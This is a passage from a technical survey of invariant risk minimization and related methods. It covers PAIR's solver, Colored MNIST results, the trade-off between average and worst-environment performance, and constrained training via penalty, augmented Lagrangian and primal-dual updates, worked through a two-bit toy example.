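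Each step of the balance phase, which uses a solver by Mahapatra and Rajan, goes as follows:

1. Multiply each term by its preference and measure how far the three products are from being equal.
2. Work out the direction of change that would bring them closer to equality.
3. Choose non-negative weights for the three gradients, adding up to 1, so that the combined step follows this direction as closely as possible. To first order, the step must not increase the term that exceeds its preferred share the most.
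4. Update the network with the weighted gradient.

The weights therefore change throughout training. The solver requires the full gradient of every loss, which takes a lot of computation for large networks, but Chen and colleagues found that using only the final layer's gradients worked at least as well on Colored MNIST. The solver also requires non-negative losses, but their unbiased estimate of L_IRM can be negative because it multiplies derivatives from two independent batches. When it is negative, they multiply it by a negative constant, which they describe as a heuristic.

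The choice of preference is also heuristic. Chen and colleagues give the OOD terms large values because they think these terms must be small for the model to perform well outside the training environments. They give the variance the largest value because it is easier to reduce. They report that test accuracy stayed high over a reasonable range of preferences.

Their finite-sample theorem offers little support for such large preferences, because the number of examples it requires grows with the square of the largest one. If the candidate models include the invariant predictor of the two-bit example and the preference has to hold to within 1, a preference of 10¹² requires more than 10²⁵ examples. Like the theory of Chamon and colleagues, the theorem also assumes that each OOD term is an expected loss on single examples, but the IRM and V-REx terms are not.

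### Colored MNIST: the extra term or the solver?

Chen and colleagues tested PAIR on the original Colored MNIST and on a modified version with α = 0.1 and training environments at β = 0.2 and 0.25, where Kamath and colleagues had found that IRMv1 fails. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 | 73.3 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
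| V-REx | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Both penalties, fixed weight | 65.8 | 81.6 |
| PAIR | 69.2 | 83.7 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 90 |

Chen and colleagues chose the settings for every method by accuracy on validation data distributed like the test environment. The figures therefore show what each method can achieve when tuned on data that a real user would not have.

PAIR beats IRMv1 by 1.9 points on the original task and 6.9 on the modified one. V-REx alone beats IRMv1 by 1.3 and 6.1 points. Adding the IRM penalty to V-REx with a fixed weight lowers the score by 2.8 and 1.3 points, and replacing the fixed weight with PAIR's solver raises it by 3.4 and 2.1. PAIR therefore gains 0.6 and 0.8 points over V-REx, about the size of the spread between runs. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on other hardware, the gain was 0.3 points on both tasks.

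Most of the improvement over IRMv1 comes from the variance term. The solver mainly undoes the harm from combining the two penalties carelessly. The fixed-weight row uses the same weight for both penalties, so part of that harm may come from a poor ratio. In a wider search, with separate weights from 1 to 10¹² and several lengths of the first phase, the fixed-weight sum still did no better than PAIR. This makes PAIR useful when there is little time for tuning, but it does not show that PAIR reaches solutions no fixed weights could. In the two-bit example, large enough fixed weights on both penalties bring the solution arbitrarily close to the invariant predictor.

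Two gaps in the experiments make the solver's contribution hard to measure. After the first phase, Chen and colleagues switched PAIR from Adam to stochastic gradient descent with momentum and used larger learning rates, so the solver was not the only change. They also did not run the solver on the average loss and the variance alone. They expected fixed weights to cope with a single OOD term, but that run would have shown whether the IRM term contributes anything when the solver is used.

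The IRM penalty was paired with V-REx and with five other out-of-distribution (OOD) terms. Averaged over the two tasks, the solver did better than fixed weights in four of the six pairings and worse in the other two. The largest gain, from 62.7% to 74.0%, came in a pairing where the fixed-weight sum had done worse than either penalty alone.

A further experiment started from a network trained only on grey images. With α = 0.1, the network lost its invariance when training continued with IRMv1 or the fixed-weight sum, but kept it with V-REx or PAIR. This again suggests that the variance term is the one that matters for α = 0.1, and that PAIR's solver protects against the IRM penalty.

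### The sine regression

One experiment in the paper is a regression with two inputs, in which Y = sin(X1) + 1 and X2 has no effect. In the harder version, the training points come from two narrow clouds centred at (−0.9, −2.2) and (1, 2). The clouds overlap in X1 between −2 and 2, so in that range an invariant prediction should not change with X2. Chen and colleagues trained a small network on 2,500 points from each cloud and tested it on the square where both inputs run from −4 to 4.

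The predictions of ERM, IRMv1, V-REx and the fixed-weight sum all varied strongly with X2. PAIR's predictions depended almost only on X1, even between the clouds. In an easier version with points spread evenly over two rectangles, the penalised methods recovered part of the pattern, and PAIR recovered nearly all of it.

None of the three terms can explain this result. The label is a noiseless function of X1, so a network that fits both clouds perfectly has zero average loss, zero L_IRM and zero variance. The clouds are more than ten standard deviations apart in X2, so a flexible network can fit both and take any values in between. PAIR's advantage must come from the path its training takes or from the choice among six preference vectors. The sine regression is therefore evidence for the solver on one small problem, but it is not evidence that combining the constraints identifies the right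 predictor.

### Invariance measured by calibration

Accuracy is an indirect test of whether a method satisfies the IRM condition. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, looked for a more direct test. A model is calibrated if, for instance, it is right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. The IRM condition, applied to a model's output, requires the mean label for a given output to be the same in every environment, so a model that is equally overconfident in every environment can satisfy it.

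Such a check can detect the mismatch between predictions and mean labels at the third intersection, even though L_IRM is zero there. When the first bit is +1 and the second is −1, the predictor outputs 0.294, but the mean label for that input is 0.05 at β = 0.11 and 0.71 at β = 0.4.

Yoshida and Naganuma grouped predictions by confidence, averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, and computed the variance of this calibration error across environments. They compared ERM, IRMv1, PAIR and three other variants, among them IB-IRM, which adds a penalty on the variance of the extracted features. The datasets were rotated digits, PACS (art, cartoons, photographs and sketches) and VLCS (photographs from four collections). They stopped training early to keep test accuracies comparable. Lower values mean more consistent calibration:

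| Method | Rotated digits | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.21 | 19.86 | 17.97 |
| IRMv1 | 3.61 | 23.62 | 65.99 |
| IB-IRM | 0.17 | 22.10 | 5.80 |
| PAIR | 11.17 | 6.19 | 33.50 |

PAIR was the most consistent method on PACS but the least consistent on rotated digits, where it also had the lowest test accuracy (82.7%, against 88.3% for ERM). The uncertainty is large because each method was run three times. PAIR's standard deviation was 7.5 on PACS and 19.7 on VLCS. The measure is also coarse, because two environments can have the same total calibration error even if the model is overconfident at different output levels in each. Even so, if minimising both OOD terms reliably produced the invariance that IRM aims for, PAIR should have beaten ERM on more than one of the three datasets.

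In these three datasets, the environments differ mainly in what the inputs look like. On Colored MNIST, where the relationship between colour and label changes, PAIR, IRMv1 and IB-IRM each had similar calibration in the training and test environments, while ERM was much worse calibrated in the test environment.

### Later ways of merging the two ideas

PAIR keeps the two penalties separate, whereas Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, apply V-REx's idea to the IRM penalty itself. They start from a weakness of L_IRM in large networks. They show that if the training risks add up to at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2·L·δ, where L limits how fast the derivative changes with the multiplier. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore satisfies the IRM bound almost automatically,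 whichever features it uses.

The proposed remedy squares the derivative for each example and then averages, whereas IRMv1 averages the derivatives before squaring. The new penalty is linear in the data distribution, so negative weights can extrapolate it to imagined environments, just as MM-REx extrapolates risks. One version uses the largest extrapolated penalty, and the other adds the variance of the penalties across environments to their sum.

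Squaring first changes which predictors the penalty favours. In the two-bit example with α = 0.25, the invariant predictor has a per-example penalty of 0.1875 in each environment, for a total of 0.375. The ERM predictor has penalties of 0.099 and 0.180, for a total of 0.280. The sum alone would therefore favour the ERM predictor, which uses the spurious bit, and only the comparison between environments penalises it.

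In image experiments with a larger network, the variance version raised IRMv1's accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%, and its average over four datasets from 68.2% to 69.3%. The worst-case version raised accuracy on Colored MNIST to 66.8%, but its average was slightly lower than IRMv1's, at 68.0%. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute its weaker result to abrupt changes in which environment has the highest penalty. They also found that ordinary IRMv1's training penalty fell almost to zero late in training, although it did worse on the test environment than either new version, as their theorem would suggest. They discuss PAIR but did not include it in the comparison.

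Other recent work keeps only one of PAIR's two parts. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) applies the Pareto approach to the gradients of the training environments, looking for an update that agrees with all of them. *RMBRec* (2026), which recommends items based on several kinds of user behaviour, treats IRMv1, a simplified IRMv1 and the variance of the risks as alternative penalties. The variance penalty gave the best overall results, which is consistent with its contribution to PAIR's gains on Colored MNIST.

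## The trade-off between average and worst-environment performance

IRM, V-REx and PAIR all accept a higher average training loss than ERM in return for what is usually called better "worst-case performance". That phrase can mean either the worst training risk, which group DRO minimises, or the OOD risk, which also counts unseen environments. Anyone with the training data can estimate the average training loss and the worst training risk, but a model can do worse than another on both and still have the lower OOD risk.

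### Tightening the bound in the two-bit example

In the original two-bit example (α = 0.25, training environments at β = 0.1 and 0.2), a bound ε on the variance limits the standard deviation of the two training risks to √ε:

0.1·|w2|·|1 − 0.5·w1| ≤ √ε.

The table shows the predictor with the lowest average loss as this limit falls, with β = 0.9 as the unseen environment. The losses in the second-to-last column start at the value Kamath and colleagues give for ERM and end at the value they give for the invariant predictor.

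| √ε | Average training loss | Worst training risk | Risk at β = 0.9 | Accuracy at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No active bound (ERM) | 0.218 | 0.269 | 0.985 | 10% |
| 0.041 (group DRO) | 0.223 | 0.264 | 0.834 | 10% |
| 0.03 | 0.240 | 0.270 | 0.690 | 75% |
| 0.02 | 0.270 | 0.290 | 0.570 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 0.314 | 0.324 | 0.464 | 75% |
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 75% |

As the constraint tightens, the average training loss rises steadily and the unseen risk falls steadily. The worst training risk first dips from 0.269 to 0.264, then climbs to 0.375. Its lowest point is the group DRO predictor, which lies on the same curve. Someone who judged models by their worst training risk would stop at that point, with an unseen risk of 0.834. Tightening further raises both the average and worst training risk, but removes more than half of the remaining unseen risk.

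Let s be the standard deviation of the two training risks. The worst training risk is then the average plus s and, from the earlier V-REx calculation, the risk in the unseen environment (β = 0.9) is the average plus 15s. Reducing s by 0.01 therefore narrows the gap between the average and the worst training risk by 0.01, and the gap between the average and the unseen risk by 0.15.

Tightening the constraint also raises the average loss. The rise per unit reduction in s is 0 at the ERM predictor, 1 at the group DRO predictor and 7 when the risks are equal. Tightening lowers the worst training risk only while this rate is below 1, but it lowers the risk at β = 0.9 throughout, because the rate stays below 15. The reduction at β = 0.9 steadily shrinks relative to the rise in average loss. Moving from ERM to group DRO raises the average loss by 0.005 and lowers the risk at β = 0.9 by 0.15, while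 reducing s from 0.01 to 0 raises the average loss by 0.061 and lowers that risk by only 0.089.

Two predictors can also have the same worst training risk but very different risks in an unseen environment. At √ε = 0.031, the worst training risk is back at ERM's 0.269, but the risk at β = 0.9 is 0.703, compared with 0.985 for ERM.

Accuracy changes abruptly at √ε = 0.032, where both bits have a weight of 0.4, while the loss hardly changes. Above that limit, the sign of the prediction follows the second bit, and the predictor is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time at β = 0.9. Below it, the sign follows the first bit and accuracy is 75% in every environment. At the limit, the loss at β = 0.9 is 0.716, well above the zero predictor's 0.5, because the two bits agree on 30% of the inputs there, and on those inputs the predictor outputs ±0.8 and is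 wrong three times in four. √ε has to fall to about 0.014 before the predictor's loss at β = 0.9 is lower than the zero predictor's. A user who needs only the predicted class could therefore stop tightening the bound much earlier than one who acts on the model's confidence.

At β = 0.9, a predictor that uses the second bit in reverse has a lower risk (0.161) than the invariant predictor at the end of the curve, but its average training loss is 1.12. Choosing it would require knowing that the relation will reverse.

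### The same trade in Colored MNIST

Neural networks show a similar pattern. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives these accuracies for Colored MNIST, in per cent:

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Network trained on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
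| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

Krueger and colleagues mark some of these results as tuned on the test set. They took their settings from Arjovsky and colleagues and changed only the penalty. The table is therefore better evidence that networks with this trade-off exist than that a user would find them without test data.

V-REx's training accuracy is 15.9 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy is 51.6 points higher. Most of the drop in training accuracy comes from losing colour as a predictor, since the network trained on grey images is already 13.9 points below ERM. The other 2.0 points come from using a penalty to discourage reliance on colour instead of removing colour from the images.

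V-REx and IRM probably still use colour a little. They lose 2.8 and 3.9 points respectively between training and test, while the grey network loses half a point.

Part of ERM's accuracy advantage on the training images would not carry over to fresh images from the same two environments. No rule based on digit and colour can average more than 85% accuracy on fresh images. ERM and group DRO both exceed 85% on the training images, so they must have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. The true in-distribution accuracy loss from V-REx is therefore closer to 14 points than 16.

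### When the sacrifice is wasted

Giving up a feature helps only if the feature's relation to the label changes enough in deployment. If the model is deployed in a hospital or country with β = 0.15, the invariant predictor has a loss of 0.375, compared with 0.218 for ERM, with no offsetting benefit.

Suppose a user expects β = 0.15 but sees some chance of a reversal to 0.9. The invariant predictor has a lower expected loss than ERM only if that chance exceeds about 20%. Near that point, an intermediate bound does better than either. Because the risk is linear in β, a 20% chance of reversal gives the same expected loss as β = 0.3. The best predictor on the curve for β = 0.3, at √ε = 0.024, has a loss of 0.328, compared with 0.371 for ERM and 0.375 for the invariant predictor. Full invariance is suited to minimising worst-case loss, but a user who cares about average loss over future environments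 will usually want a looser constraint.

Under pure covariate shift, IRM may have no advantage over ERM. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) showed that when the mean label given the input is the same in every environment, the two methods reach the same predictor in the limit of infinite data and need similar numbers of examples to approach it. When the inputs include an effect of the label, or share a hidden cause with it, ERM keeps using the spurious feature however much data it has. In the paper's linear and polynomial models, IRM comes close to the invariant predictor given enough environments.

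Ahuja and colleagues compared IRM with ERM on four versions of Colored MNIST. In the first, colour was associated with the label because of how the examples were selected, which is covariate shift. In the other three, the association came from a hidden common cause, from the label's effect on colour, or from both. IRM performed much better than ERM on these three, but neither was clearly better on the first.

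Unequal noise can make V-REx harmful under covariate shift, where Krueger and colleagues warn that it may force equally bad predictions everywhere. In an invented example, 10% of labels are wrong for clear X-rays and 30% for blurred ones. With labels of ±1 and the two-bit example's loss, the lowest possible risks are 0.18 for clear images and 0.42 for blurred ones. One hospital has 80% clear images and the other 20%, so the best predictor has risks of 0.228 and 0.372, with an average of 0.300. The two hospitals can have equal risks only if clear images are predicted as badly as blurred ones, which raises the average to 0.42. No hospital benefits, because even one with only blurred images would have a risk of 0.42 under the best predictor. That predictor already satisfies the IRM constraint, so imposing the constraint does not raise the average risk.

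Sacrificing average performance also brings little benefit when the invariant features are weak. If the first bit in the two-bit example disagreed with the label 45% of the time, the invariant predictor would be right 55% of the time and have a loss of 0.495, compared with ERM's average training loss of 0.254. The constraint would still avoid ERM's loss of 1.29 at β = 0.9, but the zero predictor, which needs no data, would do almost as well with a loss of 0.5.

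### Missing causes

Weak invariant features are common if the data record only some of the causes of the label. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study this case with a small linear model:

Y = C1 + C2 + noise,
X = C1 − C2 + noise.

All the causes and noise terms are independent and have mean zero and variance 1. C1 is unobserved, so X serves as a proxy for it. A predictor that uses only the observed cause C2 has a mean squared error of 2, and adding X reduces the error to 1.5.

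The effect of a shift depends on where it occurs. If the mean of C1 moves by 2, the error of the causal predictor rises to 6, while that of the predictor with the proxy rises only to 2.5, because X moves along with C1. If instead X gains extra measurement noise with variance 4, the predictor with the proxy again has an error of 2.5, but the causal predictor stays at 2. These figures use coefficients fitted before the shift. In the first case, discarding the non-causal input makes the model both less accurate and less robust. The relation between Y and its observed cause is also no longer invariant, since the mean of Y given C2 has moved by 2.

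Zuo and Wang propose deciding separately for each new environment whether to use the proxy. Extra noise in X raises its variance, which can be measured without labels, so their method learns from many training environments which summaries of the inputs are associated with a reliable proxy. It beat fixed choices of inputs in simulations and two applications, although the gain in one, predicting income from census data, was small. The method needs training environments where the proxy has failed and unlabelled data from the new environment. It also cannot work if a shift in the hidden cause and a shift in its proxy look the same in the inputs.

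In a study of 16 tabular datasets, Nastl and Hardt found that models given every available input did better than models given only the causal ones, both in distribution and out of it. Hidden confounders, which are unobserved variables that influence both the inputs and the label, may explain this result. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to shifts in the confounders' distribution between environments, and illustrates the problem with a regression in which Y rises with X inside every environment but falls with X across the pooled data. Ordinary regression, IRM, V-REx and group DRO all learned the wrong sign. Giving the model summaries of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and quantiles, recovered the right sign, and a proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further.

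An environment can also affect the label directly. If hospitals use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, identical patients with identical X-rays may get different labels. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, point out that in general no representation then makes the label independent of the hospital, so there is no invariant representation to find. They instead aim for the lowest average risk over new environments. Their model adds a random offset for each environment to a score shared by all environments, estimates from the training data how much the offsets vary, and averages over them to make predictions in a new environment. They report better results than invariant-learning methods in a range of such settings. The comparison suits their aim but does not establish which method performs better in the worst environment,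 because a method with low average risk can still perform badly at a hospital with very unusual criteria.

### Do in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together?

The two-bit curve would be a poor guide if a better fit to the training environments nearly always meant better performance elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) present the main evidence that it often does. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data from the training distribution against its accuracy on data from elsewhere. After they stretched the axes near 0% and 100%, the points fell close to a straight line in many cases. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size,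 training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

The line usually lies below the diagonal, so every model does worse on the new data, but the ranking of the models hardly changes. If accuracy in deployment follows such a line, a constraint that lowers in-distribution accuracy should lower deployment accuracy too, unless it moves the model off the line. Miller and colleagues leave open whether methods designed for robustness can move models off the line.

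They also found exceptions to this pattern, including some artificial image corruptions and Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a trade-off on Camelyon17. They retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks for one to ten epochs, with several random seeds. For nearly every network, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy on the known hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern became obvious when they added models trained to rely on different features from one another, which covered a wider range of accuracies. Across these models, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the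 known hospitals, then fell.

Earlier studies could easily have missed the inverse relation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy in new environments. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the models retrained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together. They found inverse relations to varying degrees on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. Anyone who selects models by in-distribution accuracy on such data will miss the ones that perform best in new environments.

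The two-bit example can produce either relation, since ERM outperforms the invariant predictor until β reaches about 0.30 and does worse beyond that. The relation also depends on which models are compared. If every model used only the first bit and they differed only in how well they had fitted its weight, their training and test losses would agree perfectly even at β = 0.9.

Label noise is another possible cause. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can make the correlation negative. They prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of a linear classifier and derive the conditions on the noise and the nuisance features that make it large. A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are flipped, so its trade-off may be sharper than it would be on cleaner data.

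Much of the disagreement is now about the test data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on spurious features. When those conditions hold, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation, but on most of the leading benchmarks they do. They conclude that these benchmarks do not test what they are meant to. This is a sound objection to using the benchmarks as evidence against IRM or V-REx, but it doesn't establish that harmful shifts are common. If the benchmarks are a reasonable sample of the shifts that occur in practice, their positive correlations still suggest that ERM is often the better choice.

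A second paper from the same year weakens that defence of ERM by looking inside the benchmarks. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each one got right. They then searched for a subset of those examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The size of such subsets varied widely:

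| Dataset | Out-of-distribution examples | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 |

A search through thousands of examples might find a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues tested each subset on models that were not used to choose it. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples that models misclassified most often had only a weak one, so the chosen examples are not merely the hardest. Some also share recognisable features. In the wildlife photographs, the subset contained partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out resembled the training data, with the animal centred and in daylight. The result for PACS suggests that the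 problem is minor on some datasets.

Overall accuracy can hide such a group. Suppose that in a test set for the two-bit example, 90% of the cases have β = 0.15 and the rest have β = 0.9. ERM is right 77.5% of the time overall and the invariant predictor 75%. In the cases with β = 0.9, where the correlation is reversed, ERM is right 10% of the time and the invariant predictor still 75%. Whether the constraint is worth losing 2.5 percentage points of overall accuracy depends on who or what is in those cases.

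The trade-off also appears when people address spurious correlations by changing the training data rather than adding a penalty. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on increasing numbers of examples where a spurious feature points to the wrong answer. Both models improved on types of spurious correlation that were absent from the fine-tuning set, but got worse on ordinary images. They may have learned a new shortcut, such as avoiding the obvious answer, in which case robustness does not require losing all of that accuracy.

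## Training methods that enforce the constraints

With two bits, a search over w1 and w2 finds the best predictor under any bound. A neural network has far too many parameters to search this way. It is trained by gradient descent, so the constraints have to be part of the training objective. The penalty method, the augmented Lagrangian and primal-dual training all include them there, but differ in how they set the weight on each constraint.

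A cut-down version of the two-bit example shows how. Keep α = 0.25 and training environments at β = 0.1 and 0.2, fix the weight on the first bit at 0.5, and train only w, the weight on the second. The risk formula then gives

average training loss = 0.375 − 0.525w + 0.5w²,

gap = R(β = 0.2) − R(β = 0.1) = 0.15w.

Without a constraint, the best value of w is 0.525, where the gap is 0.079. The invariant predictor has w = 0 and no gap.

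### The penalty method

The penalty method adds the squared violation to the loss:

```
choose a weight μ
repeat:
    train on  average loss + μ · gap²
    (optional) raise μ
```

In the toy problem the minimum is at w = 0.525/(1 + 0.045μ), which is never exactly zero. Any fixed weight μ therefore leaves some violation, and the weight has to keep rising to remove it. As it rises, the objective becomes steep in one direction, with a curvature of 1 + 0.045μ. Gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, a limit of 0.0044 at μ = 10,000. If w1 were also free, the curvature in the w1 direction would still be about 1, and at such a learning rate an error in w1 would take more than 200 steps to shrink by two thirds. The high curvature thus causes the instability and slow convergence that Huh and Baidya criticise.

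### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian keeps the squared term at a moderate weight and adds a multiplier:

```
λ = 0; keep μ fixed
repeat:
    train on  average loss + μ · gap² + λ · gap
    λ = λ + 2μ · gap
```

The update follows from the minimum of each round, where the gradient of the two constraint terms is (2μ·gap + λ) times the gradient of the gap. The factor in brackets is the current estimate of the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, and the next round uses it as λ. Once λ reaches the correct value, the squared term no longer has to contribute to the gradient at the minimum, so the gap can be zero at a finite μ.

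The table shows four rounds of each method, with full training in every round.

| Round | Penalty method: μ | w | Highest stable learning rate | Augmented Lagrangian (μ = 100): λ | w | Highest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0955 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.0955 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0114 | 0.043 | 2.86 | 0.0174 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0044 | 3.38 | 0.0032 | 0.36 |
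| 4 | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00044 | 3.48 | 0.0006 | 0.36 |

The multiplier is approaching 3.5, the exact solution's multiplier on the difference between the two risks. The penalty method gets closer to zero per round, but each round needs a learning rate about ten times smaller. Huh and Baidya state that the augmented Lagrangian usually works with weights around 10 and without fine tuning.

### Primal-dual training with a tolerance

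Both methods above aim for a gap of exactly zero. Primal-dual training accepts any value up to a tolerance ε. In the version that Ramirez and colleagues use as their main illustration, the multiplier and the model take turns:

```
λ = 0
for each batch:
    violation = measured term − ε
    λ = max(0, λ + η · violation)
    take one gradient step on  average loss + λ · (measured term − ε)
```

The multiplier increases while the model violates the bound and decreases while the model is strictly within it, but it cannot go below zero. Setting the multiplier's step size η to zero gives ordinary training with a fixed penalty weight.

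Suppose the gap may be at most 0.03, which allows w up to 0.2. The run below uses η = 20, with full training between updates to keep the arithmetic short.

| Update | λ | w | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.525 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.379 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 0.298 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 0.254 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 0.230 | 0.034 |
| Limit | 2.17 | 0.200 | 0.030 |

The unconstrained model already meets a looser tolerance of 0.09. With λ starting at 1, the gap is 0.056, so the first update lowers λ to 0.33. The second update would make λ negative, so λ stops at zero and training returns to w = 0.525. The same loop therefore handles active and inactive constraints, and nobody has to know beforehand which constraints are active.

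The multiplier update adds little time to each training run because it needs only a few additional operations. Ramirez and colleagues measured increases of 5.2% in one experiment and 1.6% in another.

### Overshoot and damping

Networks do not train to completion between multiplier updates. If w takes only one gradient step at a time, with a learning rate of 0.1 and the same η = 20, it falls slowly while the multiplier λ accumulates violations. By the ninth step λ has reached 5.0, more than twice its correct value. This pushes w down to 0.05, far below the permitted 0.2, before it recovers. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, explain that oscillation occurs because the multiplier depends on the whole history of violations, so after a long period of infeasibility it is too large and enforces the constraint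 beyond the stated level.

One remedy resets the multiplier λ to zero as soon as the model satisfies the bound. Sohrabi and colleagues warn that a noisy measurement can trigger the reset by mistake. The reset would also undo progress on the toy problem, because at its solution the gap equals the bound and λ has to be 2.17.

Their own remedy comes from control engineering. The plain update is an integral controller, which sums past errors. A PI controller adds a term proportional to the current error:

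λ = max(0, 20 × the sum of violations so far + 150 × the current violation).

With 150 as the second constant, w in the toy problem falls smoothly and never drops below 0.194. The algorithm of Sohrabi and colleagues can also smooth the current error with a moving average. On a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin), their algorithm was the only method tested that reached the correct multipliers, although every method classified the training data perfectly. Momentum, the usual way to speed up ordinary training, did not stop the oscillation.

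Damping matters even more when the trade-off curve is concave. In the earlier example that minimised cos x while bounding sin x, plain primal-dual updates do not converge, because for every fixed multiplier the Lagrangian curves downwards at the solution. The augmented Lagrangian's squared term can reverse this curvature. With the bound at 0.5, the Lagrangian's curvature at the solution is −1.15 and the squared term adds 1.5μ, so any μ above 0.77 makes the solution a local minimum. Ramirez and colleagues found that a PI controller reached the correct solution at every bound they tested.

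*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) shows that the two methods are equivalent when the model takes a single first-order step between multiplier updates. Otherwise, the paper recommends the explicit augmented Lagrangian.

*Cooper* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez et al., 2025) is an open-source library for PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. It provides the plain, alternating, augmented and PI updates, so users only have to write a function that returns the loss and the constraint violations. Its predecessor for TensorFlow, TFCO, is no longer actively maintained. Other packages, such as CHOP, GeoTorch and JAXopt, rely on constraints with a special structure, such as an efficient way to project a model back onto the feasible set. The IRM and V-REx constraints lack such structure.

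### IRMv1 trained both ways

Huh and Baidya provide the most direct comparison for IRM, training the same IRMv1 constraint with the penalty method and with the augmented Lagrangian on three image-classification tasks. The first task is the original Colored MNIST. The second is a variant in which the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time, while the colour agrees 100% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. The third, Shape-Texture, uses images of two overlaid waves. The direction of the coarse wave predicts the label consistently across environments, while the direction of the fine wave predicts it well in training but not at all in the test environment.

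| Task | Test accuracy, penalty | Test accuracy, augmented Lagrangian | Test loss, penalty | Test loss, augmented Lagrangian | Test loss, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Second version | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Shape-Texture | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

(The oracle is a network trained by ERM on data without the spurious correlation.)

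Accuracy improved greatly, but the loss did not improve on the original Colored MNIST and was still almost double the oracle's on the second version. Huh and Baidya warn that accuracy alone can hide such a failure of invariance, as it did in the two-bit example with α = 0.1.

The runs also differed in more than the algorithm. The penalty runs used a weight of 10,000 and limited the size of each gradient, whereas the augmented Lagrangian runs used a weight of 1 or 10 and no limit. In a wider search, Huh and Baidya drew penalty weights between 100 and 100,000, but for the augmented Lagrangian on Colored MNIST they drew weights between 1 and 10. These ranges do not overlap, so the lower weight may account for part of the improvement.

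Results with the paper's own MRI constraint depended less on the training method. Test accuracy on the three tasks changed by at most four percentage points between the penalty method and the augmented Lagrangian, though the loss on the second version fell from 0.40 to 0.29.

### Collapse to the zero predictor

All three penalty runs ended with a training and test loss of 0.69, or ln 2, which is the cross-entropy of a model that always outputs zero and so gives both classes equal probability. In a regression version of Shape-Texture, the loss was 1.00, which is also what a model that always outputs zero would get. The accuracy of 0.23 on Colored MNIST is consistent with these results, because the outputs had shrunk almost to zero but in many runs their signs still followed the colour.

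The penalty barrier between the zero predictor and the invariant one, described earlier for the two-bit example, appears only at high weights. Consider predictors of the form t·X1 with α = 0.25, and add μ times the IRMv1 penalty to the average loss. The slope of this objective in t is

(t − 0.5)·(8μt² − 2μt + 1).

The first factor gives the invariant predictor at t = 0.5. The second has roots only if μ is at least 8. Above that weight, the objective has another minimum close to zero, with a ridge between the two minima. The ridge is 0.007 high at μ = 10 and about 78 high at μ = 10,000, where the second minimum is at t = 0.00005. A network that starts with small outputs starts on the side of the ridge near zero, away from the invariant predictor.

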